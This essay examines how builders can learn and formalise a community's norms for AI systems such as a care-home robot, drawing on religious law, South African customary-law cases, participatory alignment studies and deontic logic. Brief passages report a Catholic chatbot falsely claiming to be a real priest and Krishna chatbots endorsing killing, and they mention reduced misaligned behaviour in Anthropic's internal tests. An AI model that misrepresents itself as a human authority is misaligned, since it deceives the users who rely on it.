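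Starting from texts also favours some religions over others. The anthropologist Webb Keane, whom the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), objects to treating religion as a rule book, an idea he associates with scriptural religions. In practice, these are mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. People learn Shinto mainly by taking part in rituals at shrines, so a builder who looks for its rule book will find little and may wrongly conclude that Shinto has few rules.

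### What to wear to a baptism

Suppose a resident asks the robot what she and her husband should wear to their great-grandson's baptism. She hasn't been inside a church for fifty years.

The best-known text is 1 Corinthians 11, where Paul writes that a man should not cover his head when he prays, and that a woman who prays with her head uncovered disgraces it. A robot that had only these verses would tell her to wear a scarf. But later in the chapter Paul writes that a woman's long hair is given to her as a covering, and some readers conclude that hair is enough. He ends by telling anyone who disputes his argument that the churches have no other custom, so even his argument relies partly on what first-century congregations did.

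Later authorities changed their minds about the passage. The Catholic Church's 1917 Code of Canon Law told women to cover their heads in church and men to bare theirs. *Inter Insigniores*, a 1976 declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, described the veil requirement as a minor matter of discipline that probably came from the customs of Paul's time and was no longer binding. The 1983 code left the rule out.

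Local practice differs again. In most Catholic parishes in western Europe, few women now cover their heads, and nobody minds if one does. In many Russian Orthodox churches, most women wear a scarf, and the parish keeps a few by the door for visitors. Guards at St Peter's Basilica in Rome turn away people with bare shoulders or knees, but Paul doesn't mention shoulders or knees in this passage. A robot that relied on the passage alone would therefore tell a woman visiting St Peter's to cover her head, which she no longer needs to do, and fail to tell her to cover her shoulders and knees.

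The robot should first ask which church it is. If she doesn't know, it can suggest clothes that cover her shoulders and knees, and a scarf in her handbag, which does no harm if unused and might spare her embarrassment. It can also offer to ring the parish office. Her husband should take his hat off in the church, though he would probably have to wear one in a synagogue.

### Custom in Islamic, Jewish and international law

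Jurists had to decide how much weight to give local practice long before engineers did. According to *On the Development of Custom as a Source of Law*, classical Islamic legal theory did not recognise custom (*'urf*) as a source of law, so jurists admitted it indirectly. They counted some practices as part of the Prophet's example or as matters on which scholars agreed, and admitted others through judges' discretion, legal opinions (fatwas) and legal fictions. Salisu, in *'Urf (Custom)*, notes that the Sunni schools of law differ in how far they accept custom.

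The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *ʿUrf (Custom)* (1988), a resolution by a council of scholars from many Muslim countries, set four conditions for relying on a custom. The custom must not contradict Islamic law, must be constant or at least predominant, and must already exist when the matter arises. The parties to a contract must also not have agreed on something else. If a marriage contract doesn't say how much of the husband's gift to the bride is due at once, a judge can look at what couples in that town usually do, unless this couple decided otherwise. But a family can't use custom to justify cutting daughters out of an inheritance, because the Quran gives daughters a share.

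The condition that the custom must already exist is useful for builders too. Residents may start to step aside for a robot in a corridor because it doesn't stop. If the builders then observed this and wrote a rule that people give way to robots, they would be justifying the robot's behavior with a habit the robot had caused.

The Academy also told jurists to consider changing customs and not rely only on the rulings in law books. The Egyptian jurist al-Qarafi gave similar advice in the thirteenth century, warning his colleagues that when a man from another country asked for a ruling, they should ask about the custom of his country and not apply their own. A century later al-Shatibi, who worked in Granada, used men's bare heads as an example. In the eastern Islamic lands, where respectable men did not go bareheaded, a bare head counted against a man's credibility as a witness, but in the western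 lands it did not. The legal rule that a witness must be of good character was the same in both places, and the rulings differed because a bare head had a different social meaning in each.

In Jewish law, custom is called *minhag*. Under the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around the year 200, an employer can't force his workers to start early and finish late where that is not the local custom. If someone travels between a town where people work on the morning before Passover and one where they don't, he has to follow the stricter practice, but he should not behave differently from the people around him in a way that leads to quarrels. Later rabbis held that custom could override an established rule in matters of money. They were much less willing to let it permit something forbidden, and some dismissed particular customs as foolish or mistaken.

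International lawyers have to find rules for states that have no common legislature. One source is custom, which the Statute of the International Court of Justice recognises as "a general practice accepted as law". Lawyers therefore look for consistent practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is legally obligatory. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the court considered whether Germany had to use a particular method of dividing the seabed with Denmark and the Netherlands. Many states had used the method, but the judges did not find that they had done so out of a sense of legal obligation. The judges observed that states perform many ceremonial acts almost without exception, but do so out of courtesy, convenience or tradition rather than legal duty. Rolling out a red carpet for visiting presidents is one such convention.

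Builders who watch the lounge face the same question. *Opinio juris* concerns what a state itself accepts as law, so it differs slightly from a normative expectation, which concerns what someone believes others think. But builders could look for the same kinds of evidence that lawyers use, such as protests against violations and the excuses violators make. A resident who apologises for sitting in someone's chair shows that she knows of a rule, while one who just looks puzzled may not think there is one.

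### What leaders know, and how they can mislead

An imam who has arranged fifty funerals can tell a machine's builders that a Muslim family will want a quick burial, who should wash the body, which relative to ring first, and what to do if a coroner delays the burial. Few residents would know all this, and most have no reason to think about it until someone dies. Leaders also know the exceptions to a rule, who may grant them, and which old quarrels make an innocent question offensive. For example, half of a congregation may have left ten years ago over where women should sit, and an engineer could collect a hundred questionnaires without learning about it.

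Leaders can also give a rule legitimacy. If the imam has checked what the robot tells residents about fasting, a resident who disagrees can raise it with him, and they already share a way of arguing about it.

But leaders often describe a rule as it ought to be. They may be among the last to find out that members no longer follow it, since a member who skips the fast is more likely to tell a friend than the imam. The Saudi husbands in Riyadh misjudged their neighbours on a subject they rarely discussed, and a leader whose members hide their doubts could easily make a bigger mistake. In many religious communities, older men hold the highest offices, so builders who consult only them won't hear directly from women or the young. Someone who has left the faith but still lives among its members has no leader to speak for him.

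*A/IS culture and context*, a collection of extracts from the engineering association IEEE's guide *Ethically Aligned Design*, advises builders to identify the norms of the specific community where they will use a machine, and to make sure these norms represent vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one. It gives a nursing home as an example of a small community whose members can still disagree.

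### Customary law under colonial rule

European governments in Africa relied heavily on community leaders as sources on local custom, and the results lasted for generations. British officials in particular preferred to govern through chiefs and to let African courts apply African custom. To learn what the custom was, they mostly asked chiefs, headmen and elders, and wrote down the answers. The colony of Natal, now part of South Africa, produced a code in 1878 and made it law in 1891. The code gave the male head of a household wide control over its property and treated women as legal minors for life.

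Terence Ranger argued in *The Invention of Tradition in Colonial Africa* (1983) that people who appealed to custom often stood to gain from it. Elders used it against young men who had begun to earn wages, men used it to keep control of women, and chiefs used it to extend their power. In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), a study of what are now Malawi and Zambia, Martin Chanock concluded that much of what the courts called customary law took shape under colonial rule. Older men, alarmed that wives and sons were leaving for the towns, told officials that in the past nobody had been free to leave.

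Colonialism also changed the position of chiefs. Before it, according to the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, they derived their authority from the community and were accountable to it. A chief whom the colonial government could appoint, pay and dismiss had less reason to care whether his people would recognise his account of their law.

Other historians think the word "invention" goes too far. Thomas Spear argued in 2003 that chiefs and officials could not make up whatever rules they liked, because a rule that nobody recognised would have been useless for governing. Ranger himself later preferred to speak of imagining traditions. On either view, writing the rules down made them harder to change. Where a family would once have negotiated over who kept the cattle, a magistrate now applied the written rule.

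### Living customary law in South Africa

South African courts applied such written versions for most of the twentieth century. According to Mireku (2010), courts decided inheritance disputes by male primogeniture, the rule that the eldest male relative inherits, until a landmark judgment in 2008. The 1996 constitution recognises customary law but also guarantees equality, so the courts eventually had to decide what to do about the rule.

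In the Bhe case of 2004, South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down a customary rule of inheritance. A man had died, leaving a partner and two young daughters in a small house in Khayelitsha, near Cape Town. Under the official rule, his father inherited the house, and planned to sell it to pay for the funeral. Deputy Chief Justice Pius Langa distinguished the official customary law in statutes and textbooks from living customary law, which people actually follow, and noted that families had already begun to adapt the rule. But the majority thought it had too little evidence of the living law to rely on it, so it replaced the rule with the ordinary law of inheritance for the time being. Justice Sandile Ngcobo would have developed the customary rule to let women inherit.

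The Shilubana case was a dispute over who should be chief, or *hosi*, of the Valoyi community in Limpopo. When an earlier chief died in the 1960s without a son, the community passed over his eldest daughter and made his brother chief. In December 1996 the Royal Family decided to end male primogeniture and make the daughter chief. The brother died in 2001, and his eldest son challenged the decision, according to the Equal Rights Trust's *South African Constitutional Court Protects Customary Law's Development towards Gender Equality* (2008). Two lower courts sided with him. The legal blog Constitutionally Speaking criticises them for concentrating on long-held traditions and ignoring the community's right to develop its own living law.

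The Constitutional Court found for the daughter in June 2008. Corruption Watch's *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2022) lists eight judges who agreed with Justice Johann van der Westhuizen's judgment. He held that past practice matters but isn't decisive, because a community may change its customs. He also held that courts have to weigh such a change against legal certainty and people's rights. On this view, according to the Mail & Guardian (2010), people can find customary law by observing the current social practices of those it affects.

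In *Succession of women to traditional leadership*, Bekker and Boonzaaier (2008) disagree with the judgment. They accept that communities should not exclude women from the office entirely, but want the change to come through gradual evolution rather than "rigid judicial or legislative decree". Their objection is weaker than it looks, because the Valoyi Royal Family had made the change itself twelve years earlier and the court only upheld it. But a royal family is a small group of leaders. Its decision shows that leaders can accept a change before their tradition does, but not what most of the Valoyi thought.

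In a later case, Mayelane v Ngwenyama (2013), the Constitutional Court consulted more people to decide whether a Tsonga man needs his first wife's permission to marry a second. After the hearing, the judges requested further evidence and received statements from people in polygamous marriages, traditional leaders and academic experts. Some said the first wife had to consent, while others said she only had to be told. According to the Mail & Guardian, six justices agreed to turn a flexible principle already present in Tsonga practice into a firm requirement of consent.

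A language model is likely to repeat the official version of such rules. Its training data probably includes the statutes, old textbooks and court reports, which people have cited and copied for a century, but hardly anything by the families who quietly let a daughter keep the house. If a user asks who inherits under a particular community's custom, the model may confidently describe a rule that chiefs gave a magistrate in the 1890s and the community has since abandoned.

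### STELA: small groups discussing examples

AI researchers have tried consulting community members directly. For *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online discussions with 44 people in the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. Each discussion involved only one of four groups: women, Latinos, African Americans or Southeast Asians.

The researchers first asked experts on hate speech which themes were relevant to each group. They had one chatbot provoke another into conversations on these themes, and picked examples that were neither clearly harmless nor very offensive. Participants rated the chatbot's replies on a seven-point scale, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. In one example, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that someone who has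 worked in industry for five years no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant worried that such an answer could discourage people from applying to university.

Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules matched what participants had said. The researchers then sorted these rules into ten categories, along with three sets that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set in each of five categories. Some rules fall into more than one category.

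| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The developers concentrated on what a chatbot must not produce. The participants cared more that it treat groups evenly, admit what it doesn't know and not assume things about the user. They also wanted it to be polite, but several stressed that it should never sacrifice truth for politeness.

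Part of the difference probably comes from the method. Participants had just read ambiguous conversations about their own group, which prompted them to talk about bias but gave them no particular reason to bring up privacy or the long-term dangers of AI. The absence of rules about human rights doesn't show that they cared less about them. Each category also covers many communities, and twelve people can't speak for Southeast Asian Americans, whose families come from countries with different languages and religions. Bergman and colleagues define norms by expectations, as Bicchieri does, but participants mostly gave their own opinions of the replies.

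Still, the discussions produced reasons, which a vote would not have. *STELA* also suggests a useful role for experts, who proposed topics and checked the wording but deferred to the participants on content. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) similarly combines community members' data with specialists' views to write tests for health chatbots.

### Collective Constitutional AI: a thousand people voting

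In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried the opposite approach, with many people and little discussion. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on principles for a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and after at least 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275.

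To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. An algorithm first divided participants into groups by how they had voted, and found two. The score of a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and that 95% of A but only 60% of B agree with a statement. It has 83% support overall, but its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing principles, which put the cut-off at 0.723. This statement would have failed. One with 90% support in A and 85% in B would have passed with 0.77.

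*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The measure protects a minority if the algorithm identifies it as a group. But suppose the algorithm puts 50 observant Muslims in a group of 650 people because they vote like the others on most statements, and they all reject one statement that everyone else accepts. Agreement in the group is still 600 out of 650, or 92%, so the statement easily passes. A small religious community can therefore be outvoted on the question that matters most to it.

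The researchers reworded the chosen statements as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two sets shared about half of their ideas, but the public's principles emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. The model trained on them showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

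None of these tests measured whether the model followed each principle, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated this. The models are also several generations old. The experiment remains useful mainly as an example of how many decisions such a process leaves to researchers. In this case, they removed and merged statements, chose the cut-off, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

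OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each for related experiments in the same year. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found that most teams used some form of voting on statements, partly because OpenAI had asked for methods that would work with at least 500 people. They question whether participation has to produce abstract principles that everybody agrees on. One team collected cases instead, which is closer to how rabbis and muftis work. They mostly answer one person's question at a time and leave later scholars to compare the answers. A record of what people wore to twenty local baptisms might have helped the resident with her scarf, whereas a principle such as "be respectful" would not have.

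### Religious bodies and AI companies since 2025

Religious bodies have also issued their own statements on AI. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution that called on members to help shape the technology. In January 2025 two Vatican offices published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It says that AI imitates some products of human intelligence without having a person's understanding, and that people should never misrepresent an AI as a person. Pope Leo XIV followed in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical of about 40,000 words.

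Most of these documents are about what people should do with AI, and builders can turn only a few passages into rules for machines. One is the warning in *Antiqua et Nova*. The Indian Express' *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* describes another, from the handbook of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The church accepts AI as a tool for learning and teaching but holds that it cannot replace divine inspiration or the individual work needed to receive it. A robot could apply this by helping a Latter-day Saint resident find a passage and declining to tell her what God wants her to do.

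Companies have started to invite religious leaders to their offices. In late March 2026, about 15 Christian leaders spent two days at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in* (Bryan, 2026) reports that they discussed, among other things, how Claude should respond to people in emotional distress. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, the aim was to help refine Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that by May the company had spoken to people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

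The ethicist Brian Patrick Green, who took part in the March meeting, thought that Anthropic was sincere, but he told Scientific American that participants had wondered "what do we do with this information now that we have it". He had been invited through a friend of a friend. Meetings are often organised through personal contacts, but this is a poor way to find people who disagree with those already invited.

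Scholars of neuroscience and character formation talked about how a mentor can serve as an external conscience, which led Anthropic to give Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. The company reported that misaligned behaviour became markedly less frequent in several internal tests, but it published no figures and didn't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause to call the tool. The experiment concerned a model's general character, so it gives no evidence that consulting leaders improves a machine's knowledge of a community's norms.

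Anthropic and OpenAI also sent representatives to a roundtable in New York in the spring of 2026, whose organisers hoped eventually to agree on a set of norms or principles informed by many faiths. Rabbi Diana Gerson, a participant, told the Associated Press that religious communities see priorities differently. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, called such efforts a distraction at best.

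A list of norms shared across traditions would probably have to be very general. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah said at the Vatican, in remarks the company published, that it had found a conviction across traditions that if this technology is coming, it must go well. Hardly anyone would disagree, but that conviction doesn't help with the details of daily life. ABC News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral view. For many norms, no such average exists. For example, no compromise would satisfy both a congregation that wants men to cover their heads and one that wants them to uncover theirs.

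### Chatbots that answer religious questions

Some religious organisations and independent programmers have built their own chatbots. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains Catholic teaching, launched one as a priest called Father Justin. It told a user that it was a real priest and reportedly approved of baptising a baby in a sports drink in an emergency, although Catholic teaching requires water. The organisation withdrew the priestly character within days and brought Justin back as a layman.

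In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that several Indian chatbots speaking as the Hindu god Krishna had told users that killing could be acceptable if it was their duty. This answer has a basis in the *Bhagavad Gita*, where Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight. But the chatbots had only the text, without the centuries of argument among Hindu commentators about what the battle stands for. Gandhi, for example, read it as a struggle within the soul.

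In *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), Farah Atif and colleagues tested general-purpose models on Islamic rulings. They asked, in Arabic and English, for the position of a specific school among the four main Sunni schools, and checked whether models declined to answer when they didn't know. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the most correct answers, but other models were better at declining. All of the models did worse in Arabic, the language of most of the sources. Newer models probably know more of the rulings, but they will still give the wrong one if they answer from the most widely documented school when someone belongs to another.

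When a resident asks the robot whether she has to fast, it can tell her what her own school generally teaches, mention that the sick are excused, and give her the imam's telephone number. It should not issue the ruling, even if its answer would usually be right. She may want an answer from someone who can take responsibility for it before God and the congregation, which a machine can't do.

### Comparing text, leader and members

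Builders can catch many of these errors by checking the three sources against each other. They should start with a narrow question, such as whether women visiting a particular church should cover their heads. They should look up the text and the main commentaries of that branch of the religion, noting the date of each. Next, they should put the question to at least two leaders separately, including someone without a senior office, such as the woman who runs the parish kitchen, and ask each of them who would disagree. Finally, they should ask members the three survey questions in private, including women, young people and those who rarely attend. Leaders should not choose the members or sit in on the interviews.

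The answers will often conflict, and the kind of conflict suggests what the robot should do. The following cases are invented.

| Text | Leader | Members | What the builders record | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women cover their heads | Agrees | Most cover their heads and think visitors should too | Agreement, with the date | Recommends a scarf |
| Women cover their heads | Agrees | Few do, and few mind | The leader describes an older practice | Says that a scarf is optional |
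| Women cover their heads | Says it no longer matters | Most don't, but many older women object to bare heads | A change that some members have not accepted | Describes both views and suggests taking a scarf |
| Doesn't mention machines | Wants no robots inside during services | Younger members would allow them | A new question on which members disagree with the leader | Waits outside, and the builders ask again in a year |

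In the last case, the robot follows the leader because waiting outside causes little inconvenience and the church is his responsibility. If a resident needed the robot's help to attend the service at all, the builders would have to weigh her interests against his objection. Even complete agreement shows only that a norm exists, not that a machine should follow it.

The builders should keep the conflicting answers on file with the rule, including who gave them and when. The officials in Natal wrote down one version of the custom, and later judges who used the code had no way of knowing what a wife or a younger son would have said.

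## Writing a norm as a rule a machine can apply

Once builders know what a community expects, they still have to turn it into rules a machine can apply. "Residents like to be greeted" is too general for a robot to act on. Builders also have to specify whether the robot should greet a resident who is half asleep at six in the morning, what it should call her, and whether it should greet her again when it comes back with the laundry.

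A usable rule states the situation that triggers it, whom it binds, and which act it requires, permits or forbids. It also lists its exceptions and indicates how strong it is. The people who maintain the rule also need dated evidence for it and the names of those who may change it. Most rules written for machines lack several of these parts, so the machine or its engineers fill them in by guessing.

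### The conditional form

Logicians write O(a | c) for "act a is obligatory in context c". They use F for forbidden acts and P for permitted ones. Three rules for the care home might be:

- O(knock | the robot is about to enter a bedroom)
- F(vacuum | residents are asleep nearby)
- P(use a first name | the resident has offered it)

Alcaraz (2026) explains in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* how the three operators are connected. An act is forbidden if leaving it out is obligatory, and permitted if leaving it out is not obligatory. Permission in this sense is only the absence of a prohibition, so everything obligatory is also permitted. People usually mean something narrower by "may". Olson (2025) argues in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that a speaker who says "you may" means the act is optional, since she would have used a stronger word if she thought it was required.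 A resident who says "you may call me Anna" is probably leaving the choice to the robot.

The context has to be part of the rule because few norms hold everywhere. When Malle, Bello and Scheutz asked participants which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms participants named applied to only one scene (*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, 2019). Malle and colleagues prefer to write such a rule with a single operator that relates the act to the context, rather than as an ordinary if-then statement, "if c, then a is obligatory". In standard logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "if the home is on fire, the robot must sing" would count as a true statement about the robot's duties as long as the home is not on fire.

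The rule must also specify whom it applies to. Malle and colleagues give the example of a machine that watches a classroom and learns that people sit quietly and raise their hands. Unless the rule is limited to pupils, the machine will classify the teacher as repeatedly breaking it. In the care home, a robot that learned from visitors might apply a norm meant for them and sit on residents' beds.

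Rules about what an act means need another form. Alcaraz distinguishes norms that regulate conduct from norms that define what an act counts as. For example, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the manager does it. Builders could use the same form for social meaning, with one rule saying that passing a resident at close range without a word counts as ignoring her, and a second forbidding the robot to ignore residents. If the meaning of silence changes, or differs in another home, they need to edit only the first rule. Al-Shatibi handled bare-headed witnesses in the same way.

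### Exceptions

An engineer can't list every exception in advance, and a robot that had to rule out each of them before acting would never greet anyone. Olson's solution is the logician Raymond Reiter's default rule, which lets a machine draw a conclusion unless it has information to the contrary. A machine told that something is a bird concludes that it can fly, and withdraws the conclusion if it is then told that the bird is a penguin. Similarly, the robot greets a resident unless it has evidence that she is asleep. An exception can have its own exception, for example if the resident has asked the robot to wake her for breakfast.

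Logicians disagree about what an exception does to the original duty. Some hold that the duty to greet doesn't exist while the resident is asleep, so a robot that passes in silence has done nothing wrong and doesn't need to make up for it later. Others hold that the duty still exists and the robot breaks it for a good reason, in which case it should probably say good morning when she wakes up.

People also revise their instructions, often in fragments. Olson built a program that stores each norm as a frame with separate slots for the context, the behaviour and the verdict, so that it can fill them in as somebody talks. In his example, Karli says, "Do not cook peppers with a plastic spatula," and later adds that it is fine if her baby son is asleep. The program adds the sleeping son to the empty context slot and leaves the rest unchanged. But by Olson's definition, the context slot specifies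 when a norm is active, and the verdict in this frame is still "impermissible". The finished frame therefore forbids the spatula when the son is asleep, which is when Karli allows it. Builders who turn interview notes into rules can easily make the same mistake of recording an exception as a condition that activates the rule.

When a person contradicts herself, the usual methods are to prefer the more specific statement or the more recent one. If Karli said "do not help me cook" weeks ago and now says "help me cook these vegetables", the robot should help with the vegetables under either method. If she had said them in the opposite order, the robot should still help going by the more specific statement, but not going by the more recent one.

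### How strong a rule is

Olson's program translates "should", "ought to" and "must" into the same verdict, "obligatory", which loses a distinction people make all the time. Malle and colleagues found that English speakers largely agree on how to rank such expressions, from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden".

Their account of norms resembles Bicchieri's but adds two numbers. Prevalence is the share of people who comply with a norm. Normative demand is how strongly people insist on it, on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). The two usually rise and fall together, but when a norm is dying out, people sometimes keep insisting on it even as fewer of them comply. A robot that estimated demand from behaviour alone would then underestimate it and follow the norm too loosely.

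A single value for demand can hide disagreement, so Malle and colleagues attach a confidence interval to it. The interval would be very wide if half of the residents wanted a greeting and half objected to one. Builders should keep the interval with the rule.

The number determines how the machine uses the rule. In the design Malle and colleagues propose, a required act becomes a goal, and the strength of the demand sets its priority. A prohibition stops the machine when it is about to do something the rule forbids. Checking every possible action against every prohibition would take far too long, so they suggest that the machine work mainly from a short list of things it ought to do in the current context. If somebody asks for something that isn't on the list, the machine can ask whether the request is one of its duties.

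### Recognising when a rule applies

A machine can't apply a rule, however well its condition is written, unless it can tell when the condition holds. Malle and colleagues describe two ways a machine might do this. It could first identify the kind of situation it is in and then retrieve the norms for that situation. Or it could retrieve norms directly from individual features, such as being quiet near a sleeping person or knocking on a closed door, without identifying the situation. The two methods can support each other. Candles on a table and people in coats might mean several things, but if one of the norms associated with them is that people sing, and people are singing, the occasion is probably a birthday.

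In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought that machines could not yet recognise who was doing what to whom, and in which role. Models that interpret images and language together have since become much better at this. The researchers' advice to put such machines in places with a limited number of situations, and to tell them what to look for, still holds. A robot in a nursing home, one of their examples, does not need to know how people behave in other settings, such as a boxing match.

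They also list four kinds of evidence from which a machine could learn a norm: explicit instruction, what people do, how their actions harm or benefit others, and approval or disapproval. Each has gaps. Behaviour reveals little about prohibitions, because when everyone obeys one, the forbidden act never occurs. Behaviour can also come from desires rather than norms. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and queue for it, but only queuing is a norm. Harms and benefits help tell the two apart here, since everyone in the queue would rather be served at once. Approval is rare, because nobody is praised for queuing.

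Malle and colleagues conclude that builders should give a machine an initial set of norms for its role and community, in a form it can state and explain, and let it revise them by watching, asking and listening to corrections. They did not build such a machine, but their argument against learning from scratch is strong for a care home, where every mistake the robot learned from would affect a resident.

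### Carrying uncertain evidence as an interval

The evidence behind a rule is often thin, and a single number hides this. If a builder writes that the chance that residents expect the robot to knock is 0.5, she may mean that she has good evidence on both sides or that she has no idea. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, proposed in 2017 to combine the logic of duties with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence. A rule then has two numbers:

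c ⇒[α, β] O(a), with 0 ≤ α ≤ β ≤ 1

The lower number, α, measures how strongly the evidence supports the rule. The upper number, β, is 1 minus how strongly the evidence counts against it. The gap between them measures how much is still unknown. A builder with no evidence writes [0, 1], and one whose evidence is complete and evenly balanced writes [0.5, 0.5].

Suppose a nurse says that residents expect the robot to knock, and the builders consider her 60% reliable on this. They assign 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "don't know", which gives the interval [0.6, 1]. A cleaner, whom they consider 50% reliable, agrees. They have learned nothing only if neither is reliable, which has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the interval narrows to [0.8, 1].

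Now suppose the cleaner says the opposite. The two can't both be reliable, so the theory discards that case, which had a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and rescales the remaining 0.7.

| Who is reliable | Weight | After rescaling | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the nurse | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.43 | Knocking |
| Only the cleaner | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.29 | Not knocking |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.29 | Nothing |

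The interval is now [0.43, 0.71]. The robot's response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Knocking is harmless even if the person doesn't care, but walking in could harm somebody who does, so the robot should knock while the builders find out more.

The method assumes that the sources are independent. If the nurse and the cleaner are both repeating what the manager told them, the builders have counted one opinion twice. Rescaling also hides disagreement between sources, so the builders should note how much weight they discarded. The interval shows how much is still unknown, which is different from how divided the community is. If all 100 residents have answered and 50 object, further interviews won't resolve the split.

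The same format works for rules about what people mean. *DS Theoretic Learning of ISA Comprehension Norms* attaches an interval to rules for inferring a speaker's likely intention from an utterance and its context. If a resident next to an open window tells the robot "it's cold in here", she is probably asking it to close the window. A robot with a wide interval for that rule would ask her before closing it.

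### Whether a norm between people binds a robot

So far the evidence has mostly been about how people treat each other. In *The Need for an Empirical Research Program Regarding Human–AI Relational Norms* (2025), Reinecke, Earp and three co-authors question whether it carries over to machines that take on human roles. They start from earlier research on what Americans expect of different relationships, which distinguished four functions a relationship can serve: care, the exchange of benefits, hierarchy and mating. People expected a lot of care between siblings and little exchange or hierarchy, and the reverse between a boss and an employee. These expectations also predicted what other people would condemn. For example, ignoring somebody's emotional needs seemed worse between friends than in a relationship with weaker norms of care.

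Several of these functions make less sense with a machine. Friends are supposed to look after each other, but Reinecke and Earp assume that AI systems will have no needs for the foreseeable future, so the human has nothing to look after. Exchange makes less sense too, because it is unclear how anyone could repay a machine, and the company behind it also benefits from the relationship. According to one study that Reinecke and Earp cite, people may act as though AI systems wanted money while saying that the systems don't.

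The paper proposes asking people how far each function should apply to an AI assistant, teacher or companion, then testing whether their answers predict their moral judgments. In one scenario, an AI companion would tease someone who has just said she is sad. The paper is a research plan with no results, so builders of a care robot can't use it to look up how far each function should apply.

Asking whether the robot is bound by the norm combines two questions. The first is whether residents expect the robot to greet them and would mind if it didn't, which builders can find out by asking about the robot specifically. The second is who has failed if it doesn't greet them. A resident can hold it against a nurse who walks past in silence, but holding it against a robot achieves nothing. If there is a duty to greet residents, it belongs to the home that chose the robot and the company that built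 it. A rule can be worth installing even though the machine has no duty to anyone.

Another possible answer is that the robot should not greet residents at all. When a nurse greets a resident, the resident knows that somebody has noticed her and might notice if she looked ill. Some residents may like the same greeting from a robot, but others may find it pointless or alarming, or feel that the home is pretending to give them company.

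### Ways of installing a rule

Builders can put a rule into a machine in five main ways.

| Way | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | A rule it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Engineers can inspect it, and the machine applies it every time | They have to foresee the situations, and the sensors have to recognise them | Stop when a person is within half a metre |
| The developer's written guidelines | They can include reasons, which a language model can apply to new cases | The wording is open to interpretation, and one text has to serve many communities | Be polite in a way that suits the people present |
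| Training examples | They convey things that are hard to describe, such as tone and timing | Nobody can read off exactly what the machine learned, and it may copy bad habits | How long to wait for a slow speaker to answer |
| Instructions from the deploying organisation | The home can fit them to its own residents and change them in minutes | The model may misapply them, and the home may write a bad rule | Use surnames in the lounge |
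| Learning on the spot | The machine can adapt to one person and notice when a norm changes | It makes its mistakes on real people, and a few of them can mislead it | Mrs Novak wants the robot to call her Anna |

Where to put a rule depends mainly on how bad a mistake would be and how often the rule will change. A rule against blocking the fire exit belongs in code, because it is the same every day and nobody should be able to persuade the robot to break it. A resident's preferred name belongs in the robot's memory.

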